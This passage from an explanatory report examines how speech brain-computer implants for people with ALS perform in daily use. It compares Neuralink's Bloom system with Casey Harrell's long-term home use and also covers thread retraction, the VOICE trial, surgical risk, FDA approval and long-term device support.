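Fear, choking or lack of oxygen could also change how he attempts speech and what his neurons do. The research teams train decoders on calm sentences and have no obvious way to test them in a real crisis. The error rate in an emergency could be much higher than 5.8%. The teams could run a mild stress test, such as asking a participant to give an address quickly while an alarm sounds, but that would be very different from being unable to breathe.

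Shock should never have to rely on Bloom alone to call for help. He needs an alarm that works without the implant, the decoder or the iPhone, perhaps a switch next to whichever muscle he controls best. It should connect him to a carer or a monitoring service that already has his address and medical details. As ALS progresses, someone has to check regularly that he can still operate the alarm. In many parts of the United States, but not all, he could also silently text a prepared address to 911, so his family should find out beforehand whether their local centre accepts texts.

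They can also call the centre's non-emergency number and ask it to arrange a test call, which would show whether the generated voice gets through, how the operator reacts and how long the exchange takes. No such test appears in the accounts of the home visit.

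## What long-term home use has shown

The error rate behind these estimates for Shock's calls comes from one participant's first week with Neuralink's decoder. The record for Casey Harrell, who uses the decoder built at UC Davis, covers nearly two years. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how he used his implant at home, mostly with no researcher in the house.

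### Harrell's implant and his mornings

In the summer of 2023, surgeons placed four small arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of Harrell's motor cortex that controls speech. Wires run under his scalp to two metal sockets, called pedestals, which stick out through the skin. Cables connect these to four computers on a wheeled cart.

Harrell cannot start the system himself. In Harrell and Card's *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, he explains that his wife turns on the computers, removes the pedestals' caps, cleans the skin around the pedestals and plugs in the recording equipment. Setup takes about 20 minutes, and the system can then run for up to 19 hours without help. The "independent use" in the study's title means use without researchers. If no trained carer is around in the morning, Harrell has to manage without the BCI.

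Once the system is running, it detects his attempts to speak and shows the decoded words on a screen. He looks at on-screen buttons to correct a sentence, rate its accuracy, have the computer read it aloud in a copy of his old voice, or type it into his own computer. About a year after the operation, the team added a mouse pointer, which he moves by imagining movements of his right hand. He used it for about two hours a day on average.

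Before the implant, Harrell communicated at 6.8 words a minute through people who had learned to understand his speech, or at 6.3 by typing with a head-controlled mouse. With the decoder, he averaged 56 words a minute. He used it to talk with family, friends, colleagues and doctors, to write emails and text messages, and to keep a full-time job. The study's data end around the middle of 2025, and in his own account from June 2026, he says he now consults part time. He also reads to his daughter. At his request, the researchers added sound effects, so the computer plays a sad trombone when he says "sad trombone".

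The paper mentions video calls but no ordinary phone calls. It gives no separate accuracy figure for the video calls and doesn't explain how the generated voice got into them. Its delay figures are still useful for judging a phone call. After Harrell finished a sentence of under 20 words, the newest decoder typically took another 1.2 seconds to finalize the text. For longer sentences it typically took 5.2 seconds, which would be a long silence on the phone.

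### How much he used it

Until day 281 after the operation, the trial's rules required a research assistant to connect Harrell, so he could use the system only a few times a week. The team then got permission for his carers to connect him, and his use rose sharply.

| Days after surgery | Who connected him | Days used | Hours per day of use | Total hours (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 281 | Research assistant | 80 of 256 | 3.7 | 296 |
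| 281 to 678 | Carers | 364 of 397 | 9.5 | 3,458 |

The calculated totals add up to 3,754 hours, close to the 3,801 that the paper reports. Its abstract reports more than 3,800 hours of use with no researchers present, but the correct figure is about 3,500. That is still far more than anyone else has reported for a speech implant.

Harrell produced 183,060 sentences in this time. On days when he used the system, he averaged 8.6 hours and 412 sentences. Spread over all 653 days, including those when he was travelling or simply left it off, the averages are 5.8 hours and 280 sentences. (Dividing by the 19 months that the paper also mentions gives about 6.6 hours and 315 sentences, but 653 days is more than 21 months.)

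These are hours with the system switched on, and he spent only a small part of them speaking. He produced 1,960,163 words at an average of 56 a minute:

1,960,163 ÷ 56 = about 35,000 minutes, or 583 hours

That is 15% of the total, or 79 minutes on a typical day of use. The rest of the time, he was listening, working on his computer or doing something else while the decoder ran in the background.

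Months of use also expose faults that a short visit would miss. If a fault occurred once every 200 hours of use, Harrell would have encountered it about 19 times. If Shock had used Bloom for 9.5 hours a day during the 72-hour visit, he would have had 28.5 hours of use and only a 13% chance of encountering the fault. Even then, the engineers could have fixed it before it disrupted his day.

### Why the tests gave 99% and daily life 92%

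In the Harrell study, the 99% accuracy figure is a share of words, while the 92% figure is a share of sentences.

| | Prompted test | Daily use |
|---|---|---|
| What Harrell says | Sentences shown on a screen | Whatever he wants |
| What counts as a success | A word that matches the prompt | A sentence he rates as at least mostly correct |
| Who judges | Software that has the right text | Harrell |
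| Result | 99.2% with the newest decoder | 92% |

In daily use, the decoder got 53.3% of Harrell's sentences completely right. He corrected another 12.9% himself and rated 26.1% as mostly correct, by which he meant that at least about two-thirds of the words were right. The remaining 8% or so were wrong. Someone on the phone would have heard each sentence before he could correct it, so only slightly more than half would have been perfect.

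The "mostly correct" category is broad. Harrell included the sentence "very decision because you will see so many jokes" in it. A friend who knew the topic might have understood that sentence, but a stranger on the phone would probably have had to ask what he meant.

The 92% is not a share of words, although news reports often put it next to the 99% as if it were. Harrell's sentences averaged 10.7 words, so if errors were independent, a word accuracy of 92% would make about 41% of them perfect (0.92 to the power of 10.7). He recorded 53.3% as perfect, which implies a word accuracy of about 94% under the same assumption. The real accuracy was probably lower, because errors bunch in difficult or long sentences.

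Much of the gap comes from how Harrell speaks. He first tried to say words aloud, then switched to moving his face silently, which he found less tiring. His speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. In prompted tests, the decoder was over 99% accurate at 30.6 words a minute with voiced attempts, and 96.5% accurate at 49.7 words a minute with silent ones. The well-known figures of 99% accuracy and 56 words a minute therefore come from two different ways of speaking.

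At these accuracies, about 92% of Harrell's sentences would be perfect with voiced attempts (this matches the other 92% only by chance) and 68% with silent attempts, assuming sentences of average length. The rest of the drop, to 53%, probably comes from ordinary conversation, in which he chose his own words, got tired, changed topic and sometimes ran several sentences together. This estimate is rough because the decoder also changed during the study, but it suggests that Harrell gave up a good deal of accuracy for speed and comfort, and he seems to have thought it worthwhile.

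According to *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of the field, a system can be said to convey a person's own words only if the user chose the content, the decoder did not already have it, and there was some check that the output matched what the user meant. Harrell's ratings provide this check, though nobody else could verify them. He said he pressed the wrong rating button for less than 1% of sentences, and he tried to be strict, marking a sentence down even for "cat" instead of "cats".

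### Keeping the decoder accurate for months

Brain signals change even when the hardware works. An electrode that moves by a fraction of a hair's width may pick up different neurons, and scar tissue can form around it. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), another review, also attributes signal changes to shifts in the brain itself, the user's mental state and the way he attempts to speak. Harrell's switch to silent speech is an example of the last.

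To deal with these changes, his system keeps retraining its decoder while he uses it:

1. At the start of the day, Harrell can repeat up to 20 sentences from the screen. He says his morning exercises take about five minutes.
2. After five or six new sentences, the software creates a small adjustment for that day's signals.
3. When he marks a sentence as correct, the software stores its text with the matching brain activity as a new training example.
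4. The software trains on the new examples together with some from three earlier days, so that the decoder doesn't adapt too closely to one morning.
5. It keeps the new version only if that version does better on sentences it has held back from the training.

The software does most of the work, but it relies on Harrell's ratings to show which sentences came out right. Rating each sentence is a minor chore in a conversation at home, but on the phone it would add to the silences unless he waited until after the call. He can also turn on a privacy mode that stops the system from saving data, so conversations held in that mode don't help train the decoder.

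None of the accounts of Bloom explains how Neuralink keeps Shock's decoder up to date. The Bloom correction keyboard he already has could supply examples for updating it, since choosing "coat" in place of "goat" identifies the word he meant.

*Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) recommends measuring three things separately: how well the signals last, how quickly an unchanged decoder gets worse, and how well an updated one performs. Harrell's signals lasted well. More than 90% of the electrodes on each array still picked up spikes after 19 months. The researchers also compared which electrodes responded most to speech on different days, using a score where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means unrelated ones. For three of the four arrays, the score stayed above 0.6 even for days more than 18 months apart. The fourth array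 had never responded much to speech.

The updated decoder held its accuracy too, and the share of correct sentences rose in the later months. These results do not show how long Harrell could have gone without updates. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* addresses that question for a much simpler system, which a person with ALS used to give six spoken commands through electrodes on the surface of the brain. The researchers did not update the decoder for three months, and its median accuracy was 90.59%. A full speech decoder, with 125,000 words to choose from, would probably need updates sooner.

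### Cables and wireless implants

Harrell's list of improvements begins with making the system portable and wireless. Shock's system is already both, but there is much less published evidence of how well it works from day to day.

| | Harrell | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | 256 on four arrays | 1,024 on flexible threads |
| Connection | Cables through the skin | Wireless |
| Computing | Four computers on a cart | An iPhone app, Bloom |
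| Starting up | A trained carer, about 20 minutes | Lock-screen control; any other help unreported |
| Use away from home | None | A coffee shop, with engineers |
| Published time without researchers | About 3,500 hours | None |

A cable has the advantage of carrying everything the electrodes record. Harrell's system takes 30,000 readings a second from each of 256 electrodes, or 7.68 million numbers a second. The decoder needs far fewer. It uses two measurements per electrode in each 20-millisecond window:

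256 × 2 × 50 = 25,600 numbers a second

The measurements contain 300 times less data than the full recording, so a wireless implant can make them inside the skull and send only those. The drawbacks are that engineers have less data to work with if the signals later change unexpectedly, and that the implant needs its own battery.

Going wireless spares users the daily plugging in and the opening in the skin, which can let in infection. ALS News Today's *1st ALS patient to get Neuralink brain implant finds new voice* describes how this changed life for Brad Smith. He types with a cursor, and the computer reads his words in a cloned voice. He previously depended on an eye-controlled computer and compared himself to Batman, stuck in a dark room. With the implant, he went to one of his children's soccer games and gave a talk at his church. Smith's implant doesn't decode speech, so his experience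 is evidence for the wireless hardware but not for the decoder that Shock uses.

### When Neuralink's threads moved

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed by a spinal injury, became the first person to receive an N1 implant in January 2024. About a month later, he lost much of his control over the cursor because the implant's flexible threads had moved out of position. According to Scientific American's *What It’s like to Live with a Brain Chip*, he first suspected a software bug. Neuralink then told him that 85% of the threads had retracted. The company did not disclose this publicly until 8 May.

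The N1 has 64 threads with 16 electrodes each, so if 85% of the threads moved, only about ten threads and 150 electrodes stayed in place. Neuralink's engineers recovered the lost performance mainly by changing the software that interpreted the remaining signals. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* says that the threads then stabilised and that Arbaugh went on to more than double the previous record for cursor control with a BCI.

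The company changed the operation for its second participant, known as Alex. Surgeons reduced brain movement during surgery and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain's surface. Neuralink reported in August 2024 that it had seen no thread retraction in Alex. Reuters had previously reported that the company already knew of the problem from its animal trials (*Musk's Neuralink says second trial implant went well, no thread retraction issue*, Reuters, 2024).

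Even if the threads stay in place, some of the N1's 1,024 electrodes may not be useful, because an electrode can be where the surgeon intended and still be too far from an active neuron. Musk said that 400 were working in the second participant, Medical Brief reports. That is well above the roughly 230 that kept working in Harrell's brain, so the N1 may have more electrodes than it needs.

Losing electrodes may still affect speech decoding more than cursor control. A cursor needs a direction, a speed and a click, while a speech decoder has to tell about 40 sounds apart. Losing the electrodes that separate "k" from "g" would do more harm than losing a few that duplicate others. The accounts of Shock's progress don't include how many of his electrodes work or whether any of his threads have moved.

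### An implant that worked for seven years

A woman in the Netherlands used a brain implant at home for longer than anyone else with ALS on record. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues, 2024) covers the period from her operation in October 2015 until she stopped using the implant in March 2023. Electrodes on the surface of her brain detected when she tried to move her right hand, and a device in her chest transmitted the signals. This gave her a simple click, which she could use to select a letter or call a carer.

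At first she used the implant only outdoors, where her eye tracker worked badly. Her eye movements then deteriorated, and by autumn 2019 she had given up the eye tracker. The researchers added a night mode in September 2020. For the next 11 months she used the BCI for 20 to 24 hours a day, mainly to call a carer, who then asked yes-or-no questions. She answered with the corner of her mouth, the last part of her body she could move at will.

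Nearly six years after the operation, her clicks became less accurate. Her carers could no longer tell whether she had called them on purpose, first at night and later also during the day. Automatic speech detection also has to solve this problem of false starts, but she had hardly any other way to explain what she wanted. The BCI had been her only means of getting attention for more than three years.

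The signal from the user's attempts to move her hand weakened, and by the eighth year it was almost useless. The researchers found no technical fault. Until she stopped using the BCI at home, the same electrodes picked up a strong response when someone stroked her hand with a brush, so they were still recording.

Brain scans from 2015 and 2023 suggest why. In the right half of her head, brain tissue filled 85% of the space in 2015 and 72% in 2023, with fluid filling the rest. Healthy ageing would account for about 3 of those 13 percentage points. The electrodes were attached to her skull, so the shrinking brain had probably moved away from them. Vansteensel and colleagues also consider the loss of neurons in the motor cortex, weaker attention and cognitive decline as possible causes. Given the brush test, the growing distance is unlikely to explain the whole failure, because it should have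 weakened both responses.

Brain shrinkage from ALS could affect the N1 differently. The N1's threads run from an implant fixed in the skull into the brain, and Neuralink reduced the gap between the implant and the brain to keep the threads in place. Shrinkage might widen that gap again and pull on the threads. This is a guess, since nobody has published both scans and thread positions from a Neuralink participant with ALS over several years. Arbaugh's recovery doesn't show whether this would happen, because his injury doesn't make the brain shrink in the same way.

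The Dutch case is in some ways reassuring, because the woman's BCI was still reliable about 12 years after her 2008 diagnosis. Harrell's signals remained good about seven and a half years after his first symptoms. But ALS progresses at very different speeds, and the Harrell study was too short to detect a decline that began in the sixth year. Harrell also uses his eyes to press the on-screen buttons. If he loses control of his eye movements, he will need the neural cursor or some other way to approve a sentence, even if the speech decoder still works very well.

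### Paradromics and the other long-term users

Few other people have used a speech implant for long, and the number of papers makes the evidence look broader than it is. Harrell is the only participant in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, the 2024 paper on his decoder, and also the participant in the streaming-voice study and the 2026 home study. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, warns about overlapping participants, small groups and incomplete long-term follow-up.

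Harrell has kept using his system since the study's data ended. Luciano's *Researcher honored for AI brain implant that helps restore speech in ALS* cites an August 2026 prize announcement that gives his total as more than 2.7 million words. That is about 740,000 more than in the study, although the announcement doesn't describe the counting method.

The closest rival to Shock's arrangement is Paradromics' wireless implant. Its first participant, a woman in her sixties from Michigan with a progressive motor neuron disease, received it in June 2026. She spoke with her grandchildren by phone, in a call Paradromics announced in September, during the same session in which she answered a surgeon's questions. By then, she had had the implant for about three months. The company quotes two of her remarks that came out without errors, but doesn't report an overall error rate or hours of home use.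 David Brandman, one of the researchers behind the Harrell study, leads the trial, so Paradromics can draw on that experience.

Neuralink has more implant users than either group. In September 2025 the company said that 12 people had used its devices for a combined 2,000 days and 15,335 hours, according to Wccftech. That is an average of 7.7 hours a day, slightly less than Harrell averaged on the days he used his system. The VOICE study started the following month, so the total includes none of its speech participants. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink had more than 30 participants across its trials by November 2026, but gives no separate figure for speech.

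Shock had lived with his implant for nine or ten months when Neuralink described the home visit. The company has not published how many hours he has used the decoder without its staff, how often he needs to recalibrate it, or whether his accuracy has changed since the spring. It has not published this information for Terry or the other people in VOICE either. Neuralink could probably measure Shock's hours of use without staff without running another experiment, because the app has to connect to the implant every time he wants to speak and could record how long each connection lasts.

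## Judging whether everyday communication has been restored

A log of Shock's hours would show how much he used the decoder, but not whether people understood him on the phone. Most research doesn't measure this either. Dohle, Swanson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 112 studies of implants for people who had lost movement or speech in *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. About 70% of the studies measured how well the decoder worked, while only 20 measured a clinical outcome, such as independence or quality of life. Those 20 studies used 20 different outcomes in total. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has called decoder scores "lab-tests" because they don't show how a person functions in daily life.

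### Eight things to measure at home

A clinician, a family or a regulator could learn much more from about three months of records of home use, if no engineer visited in that time and the team published all the results, including those from bad weeks.

The log of hours should separate the time the app was on from the time the user was speaking. It should also record remote help, because a user who needs an engineer to fix faults over the internet is not using the system independently. Neuralink has published a similar figure for a trial of cursor control. According to The Debrief, participants in that trial used their implants independently for an average of 6.5 hours a day in one month.

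The share of calls completed depends heavily on which calls the team counts. It should count every call the user wanted to make, including those that never started. Suppose he wants to make 40 calls in a month. The implant fails to connect for four of them, three listeners hang up and two calls drop, which leaves 31:

31 ÷ 40 = 78%

Counting only the 36 calls that started would give a rate of 86%. With so few calls, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 88%. The phone has no record of calls the user gave up on, so he or a carer would have to note them in a diary.

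To measure what listeners understand, the testers need to know what the user meant without giving him the words. They could ask him to move an appointment from Tuesday afternoon to Thursday morning and let him phrase the request himself. The listener would then write down what the user wanted. The testers should score strangers and relatives separately, and do the same for messages that the listener understood only after asking again.

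Recording the same calls at the listener's end would show the delay between the end of a question and the first sound of the answer. An average would hide the longest delays, so the team should also publish the delay that one in 20 answers exceeds.

False activations are harder to count, because a log of when the detector started doesn't show whether the user meant to speak. He or a carer could mark them during a few sample hours each week, including some time on calls, to give a rate per silent hour. The team should count missed and clipped remarks separately.

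Carers would time everything they do to keep the system running, such as charging the implant, positioning the phone and restarting the app. If the implant saves a wife an hour of interpreting but takes an hour of maintenance, she has no more free time than before.

A day counts as out of service if the user wanted to speak through the system and couldn't for more than, say, an hour. A system that works on 95% of days fails on about 18 days a year. Eighteen days in a row would be far worse than 18 scattered through the year, so the team should also report the longest run of days out of service.

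The user's own account of how well he communicates needs a baseline from before the operation. One suitable questionnaire is the short form of the Communicative Participation Item Bank, which asks adults with speech disorders ten questions about how much their condition interferes with things like saying something quickly, talking to strangers and getting a turn in a fast conversation. Each answer scores 0 to 3, so the maximum is 30. Someone from outside the company should ask the questions and interview the user's wife separately. His choice of device is also evidence. If he has an eye tracker too and keeps choosing it over the implant, the implant isn't good enough yet.

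### What Neuralink reported from the October visit

| Measure | What the accounts of the visit contain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with no engineer present | No figure; engineers accompanied the tests | Not reported |
| Share of calls completed | One successful call; number of attempts unknown | Partly reported |
| Share of messages understood | His wife joked with him and a barista took his order; no count | Partly reported |
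| Delay | No figure | Not reported |
| False activations | A working detector, but no error rate | Not reported |
| Carer time | No figure | Not reported |
| Days out of service | No figure; three days would be too short | Not reported |
| User's own account | He and his family gave the engineers comments; Neuralink chose what to publish | Partly reported |

Neuralink didn't fully report any of the eight, partly because it set out to build features in three days. But even in that short visit, the engineers could have counted the attempted calls and timed Shock's replies with a stopwatch.

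### Whether a company's video is good evidence

There is a good case for building features quickly in a participant's home. Brad Smith, who controls a cursor with his Neuralink implant and has a tool for correcting its drift, told ALS News Today that the drift is a good reason for human trials, because monkeys can't explain how the cursor drifts and give up when a task gets difficult. A formal trial of each version of Bloom's correction screen would have taken months, while Shock could tell the engineers within minutes which one annoyed him.

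Critics object that the company decides which results the public sees. Suppose a calling function works only 30% of the time and the engineers try it five times. The chance that they get at least one good call to film is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

An excellent function would produce a good video nearly every time, but this poor one would still produce a good video five times out of six. The video therefore shows that the function can work, but it is very little evidence of how often it does.

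זרחין makes a related complaint about the "I love you" film, which drew millions of views, saying that the real test takes years. The Drey Dossier, a newsletter critical of the company, argues that Neuralink tells investors more than it tells scientists. It cites a trial in the United Arab Emirates that passed its estimated primary completion date without a public report of how many people enrolled.

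University researchers select their results too. Dohle and colleagues suspect that some publish speed figures only when they have achieved a breakthrough, and 63% of the studies in their review had a single participant. But a journal paper has to describe the test, so outsiders know that only about half of Harrell's sentences at home came out perfect, a figure that a company would be unlikely to feature in a video.

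The critics are right about what the October video can prove, but that is no reason to stop the home visits, which are a good way to find faults even if they are a bad way to measure how often faults occur. On its next visit, Neuralink could also measure how often calls fail by announcing beforehand that Shock will attempt, say, 30 calls in a week and then publishing the outcome of every one. A livestream, which the company has used before, would prevent editing, but Neuralink could still choose its best participant.

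### What a person with ALS can already use

Even excellent results would not show that the implant was worth an operation, because Shock has other ways to communicate. An eye-tracking keyboard follows the user's gaze with a camera and types a letter when the user looks at it long enough. In a 2009 study by Päivi Majaranta and colleagues, participants could shorten this time as they improved, and their typing speed rose from about 7 to 20 words a minute over ten sessions. They did not have ALS, which often makes eye typing slower.

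Language models can recover some of the lost speed. In 2024 Shanqing Cai and colleagues at Google tested a system that expands abbreviations into full sentences. Two people with ALS who typed with their eyes wrote 29% to 60% faster with it.

A dedicated eye-tracking speech device often costs more than $10,000 in the United States, though Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, usually pays most of the bill. Recent iPhones have basic eye tracking at no extra cost. Sunlight, dry eyes, drooping eyelids or a change in head position can interfere with the tracking. Before his implant, Smith could not communicate easily outdoors or in bright light, according to Mindplex's *Neuralink posts an update on its first three patients*.

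People who can still move a finger or their head can type and have the phone speak in a copy of their own voice. Others rely on a partner who has learned to understand their remaining speech or who points to letters on a board. The partner can use context and ask questions, but the user has little privacy and can't make a call alone.

The table uses the 12-word request for milk from the earlier delay calculation to compare these methods.

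| Method | Measured speed, words a minute | Time to produce 12 words | Cost | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-tracking keyboard | 7 to 20, without ALS | 36 to 103 seconds | Free on some phones; often over $10,000 for a dedicated device | Sunlight, tired eyes or loss of eye control |
| Typing with a head-controlled mouse and a personal voice | 6.3 (Harrell) | 114 seconds | Often little beyond the computer | Neck muscles weaken |
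| Partner who interprets | 6.8 (Harrell) | 106 seconds | The partner's time | Nobody who understands the user is there |
| Speech implant | 56 (Harrell at home); 75 (Neuralink participant) | 10 to 13 seconds | Brain surgery; no commercial price | Signals, app or equipment fail |

These speeds come from different people and tasks, and 凤凰网 notes that Neuralink has not shown whether its participant's result lasted. Even so, the implant's lead is too large for differences between the tests to explain. Of the four methods, only the implant comes near the pace of live conversation.

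According to Dohle and colleagues, patients value accuracy more than speed. Typed text is slow but nearly always right, because the user can check it before the computer speaks. An eye-tracking keyboard can also play a saved phrase almost immediately. The implant's advantage is therefore greatest in conversation with a patient listener and smallest when a message has to be correct.

For a fair comparison, the same person would make the same kinds of calls with the implant and with an eye tracker, in random order over several weeks. A specialist should set up the eye tracker first, because a badly adjusted tracker would make the implant look better than it is. Neuralink has not published such a comparison for Shock.

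### What the VOICE study can show

VOICE is not designed to make that comparison. According to its registry entry (NCT07224256, reproduced in Syfrah 2025), the study has a single group of six participants, who all receive the implant and know that they have it. The only site is the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas.

Participants must be 22 to 75 years old and have severe speech impairment and limited use of their arms. The cause can be ALS, a stroke, a spinal cord injury or primary lateral sclerosis, a motor neuron disease that usually progresses more slowly than ALS. They also need a stable carer, a life expectancy of at least 12 months and the ability to communicate in English. The study excludes people with a moderate or high risk of serious complications around the operation, poorly controlled seizures or diabetes, a weakened immune system or a psychiatric disorder.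 It also excludes people who need MRI scans for another illness.

VOICE's two primary outcomes measure safety at the 12-month visit: the share of participants with an adverse event related to the device, and the share with one related to the procedure. Neither measures whether participants can complete a phone call. The researchers will continue to count adverse events for up to 48 months. The implant's "preliminary efficacy" is a secondary outcome, and Syfrah's copy of the entry gives no speed, error rate or questionnaire for judging it.

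This is normal for an early feasibility study, which tests whether a device is safe and promising enough for a larger trial. Six people are enough to reveal a common problem but may easily miss a rarer one. If a complication affects 10% of recipients, the chance that none of the six has it is

0.9⁶ = 53%

Even if no one in the group had serious complications, the true rate could still be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study* reports that none of the six participants in Synchron's COMMAND study had a serious device-related event affecting the brain or blood vessels within a year. This is encouraging, but that study was also too small to show that such events are rare.

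VOICE also requires every participant to have a stable carer, so it can't show how the implant would work for someone who lives alone. People with fast-moving ALS may die before the 48-month visit, so the long-term results will probably come mostly from those with slower disease.

The last participant should have reached the 12-month visit by the study's 2028 completion date, but follow-up continues until October 2031. FDAAA TrialsTracker lists 31 October 2029 as the deadline for reporting results, although US rules let companies request a delay for devices that the FDA has not yet approved. Neuralink does not plan to share individual participants' data, so outside researchers won't be able to check its analysis in detail.

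### Surgical risk and who might accept it

Neuralink has published little safety evidence. The Debrief's *Neuralink Submits First Human Clinical Data for Peer Review* reports that the company sent a paper on its first three recipients, including their safety outcomes, to the New England Journal of Medicine. According to The Drey Dossier, the paper had not appeared by 1 December 2026.

Neuralink says it has had no serious device-related adverse events, according to a Reuters report carried by Radio USA. If this is still true after about 30 participants, the real rate could be nearly 10% at the same confidence level. The claim also covers only serious events, which are generally those that cause death, threaten life, lead to a hospital stay or do lasting damage. It may not cover bleeding during the operation, which may be counted as related to the procedure instead of the device.

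Arbaugh lost cursor control when his implant's threads moved, but this apparently did not count as a serious event. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* noted at the time that there was no information on whether the failed parts might affect his health. Tu's broader view of safety includes the loss of functions that participants may depend on. It makes more sense for speech, because Shock would lose his voice a second time if his implant failed.

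Better long-term evidence comes from BrainGate, the research programme that includes Harrell. In 2023 Daniel Rubin and colleagues reported on 14 BrainGate participants who had lived with implants for a combined 12,203 days (about 33 years). They recorded 68 device-related adverse events. Six were serious, about one for every 5.6 years of implantation. None of the events caused permanent disability or required an implant to be removed, and nobody had an infection inside the skull. The most common problem was irritated skin around the socket. The N1 has no socket, but its battery and flexible threads could fail in other ways.

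Recovery from the operation can be quick. The first UK recipient of a Neuralink implant, who has motor neurone disease, went home the day after his surgery in October 2025, according to UCLH BRC's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*. But any brain surgery can cause bleeding, infection, seizures or a stroke. Because ALS weakens the breathing muscles, some patients may also struggle to come off a ventilator after general anaesthesia.

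Someone who can still type comfortably has little reason to take these risks, and someone who mostly writes and whose eye tracker works well probably doesn't either. Surgery makes more sense for people like Shock, who have lost their speech and have little use of their hands, if they value live conversation enough to put up with errors. They would also need reasonably strong breathing, a dependable carer and a good chance of living for several more years. A person with one year to live could spend much of it recovering, training the decoder and attending study visits.

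It is difficult to decide when to get the implant. A person who waits until eye tracking fails may by then be too weak for the operation, but having it early means taking the surgical risk while cheaper tools still work, and possibly missing a better implant two years later.

### From Breakthrough designation to approval

The FDA gives Breakthrough designation to devices that could treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively than existing options. The designation gives Neuralink's speech device more contact with FDA staff and priority review, according to Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site. By late 2024 the FDA had granted more than 1,000 designations but had authorised fewer than 150 of the devices for sale.

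To get approval, Neuralink would normally need a larger trial that gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for a stated use. It would also have to show that it can manufacture the implant consistently. On 25 November 2026, the company announced that the FDA had allowed it to start LINK, its first pivotal trial, a trial intended to support an application for approval. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) reports that LINK is for people with ALS and follows them for 24 months after implantation.

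Silverman cautions that permission to run the trial is not approval of the implant. Silverman also describes LINK as part of Neuralink's effort to let paralysed people control digital devices. A successful trial might therefore lead to approval for controlling a computer, and approval for speech might need separate evidence.

The meaning of "effective" is also unsettled. According to Dohle and colleagues, the FDA has pointed out that the field lacks an appropriate outcome measure. If the agency accepted a low word error rate on prompted sentences as evidence of effectiveness, it could approve a speech implant that people find too slow or unreliable for phone calls. Home measurements would be more expensive to collect, but they would test whether the device does what patients want it for.

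Approval would make it harder to add features as quickly as the engineers added phone calls in October. Once a device is on sale, the company generally needs FDA review for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the agency has agreed to them in advance. This would protect users from careless updates, but they might wait longer for new features.

The FDA's capacity to review Neuralink is another concern. The Drey Dossier points out that in February 2025, DOGE, the government cost-cutting team associated with Musk, fired about 20 people from the FDA office that reviews Neuralink. The agency soon asked some of them to return. The episode doesn't show that reviewers treated Neuralink leniently, but it makes publishing trial data more important, because outsiders could then check the evidence themselves.

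### Payment, upkeep and support if the company stops

FDA approval would not require insurers to pay for the implant. Medicare decides separately whether a treatment is reasonable and necessary. In 2024 it created a faster way for some Breakthrough devices to get temporary coverage, but it expected to accept only about five a year.

Neuralink has not announced a price. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that the company's projections for investors assumed a payment of $50,000 per operation. If an implant lasted five years, that would be $10,000 a year, roughly the price of a new eye-tracking device. It is unclear whether the $50,000 would include later support. The decoder may need recalibration, the app has to keep working with new versions of the iPhone's software, and a failed implant could mean another operation. An insurer that covers the surgery might not cover the years of engineering support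 that follow.

Other implant users have already lost their manufacturer's support. Second Sight made retinal implants that gave some blind people limited vision. It stopped making them in 2019 and nearly went bankrupt the next year, leaving more than 350 people with implants that were becoming obsolete. In Australia, Rita Leggett had an implant that warned her of epileptic seizures. After its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she had to have it removed, although she had offered to buy it.

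Without Neuralink's decoder and app, Shock's N1 would be useless for speech even if every electrode still worked. This could happen if the company went bankrupt or stopped supporting an old model. Terry's implant has 3,000 channels, which suggests that the hardware is already changing.

US rules don't generally require a company to maintain a participant's device after a trial. Before surgery, a family should get written answers about how long Neuralink will support the app, who would pay to remove the implant, and whether another company could take over the software. They should also keep an eye tracker or another backup in regular use, in case the app stops working.
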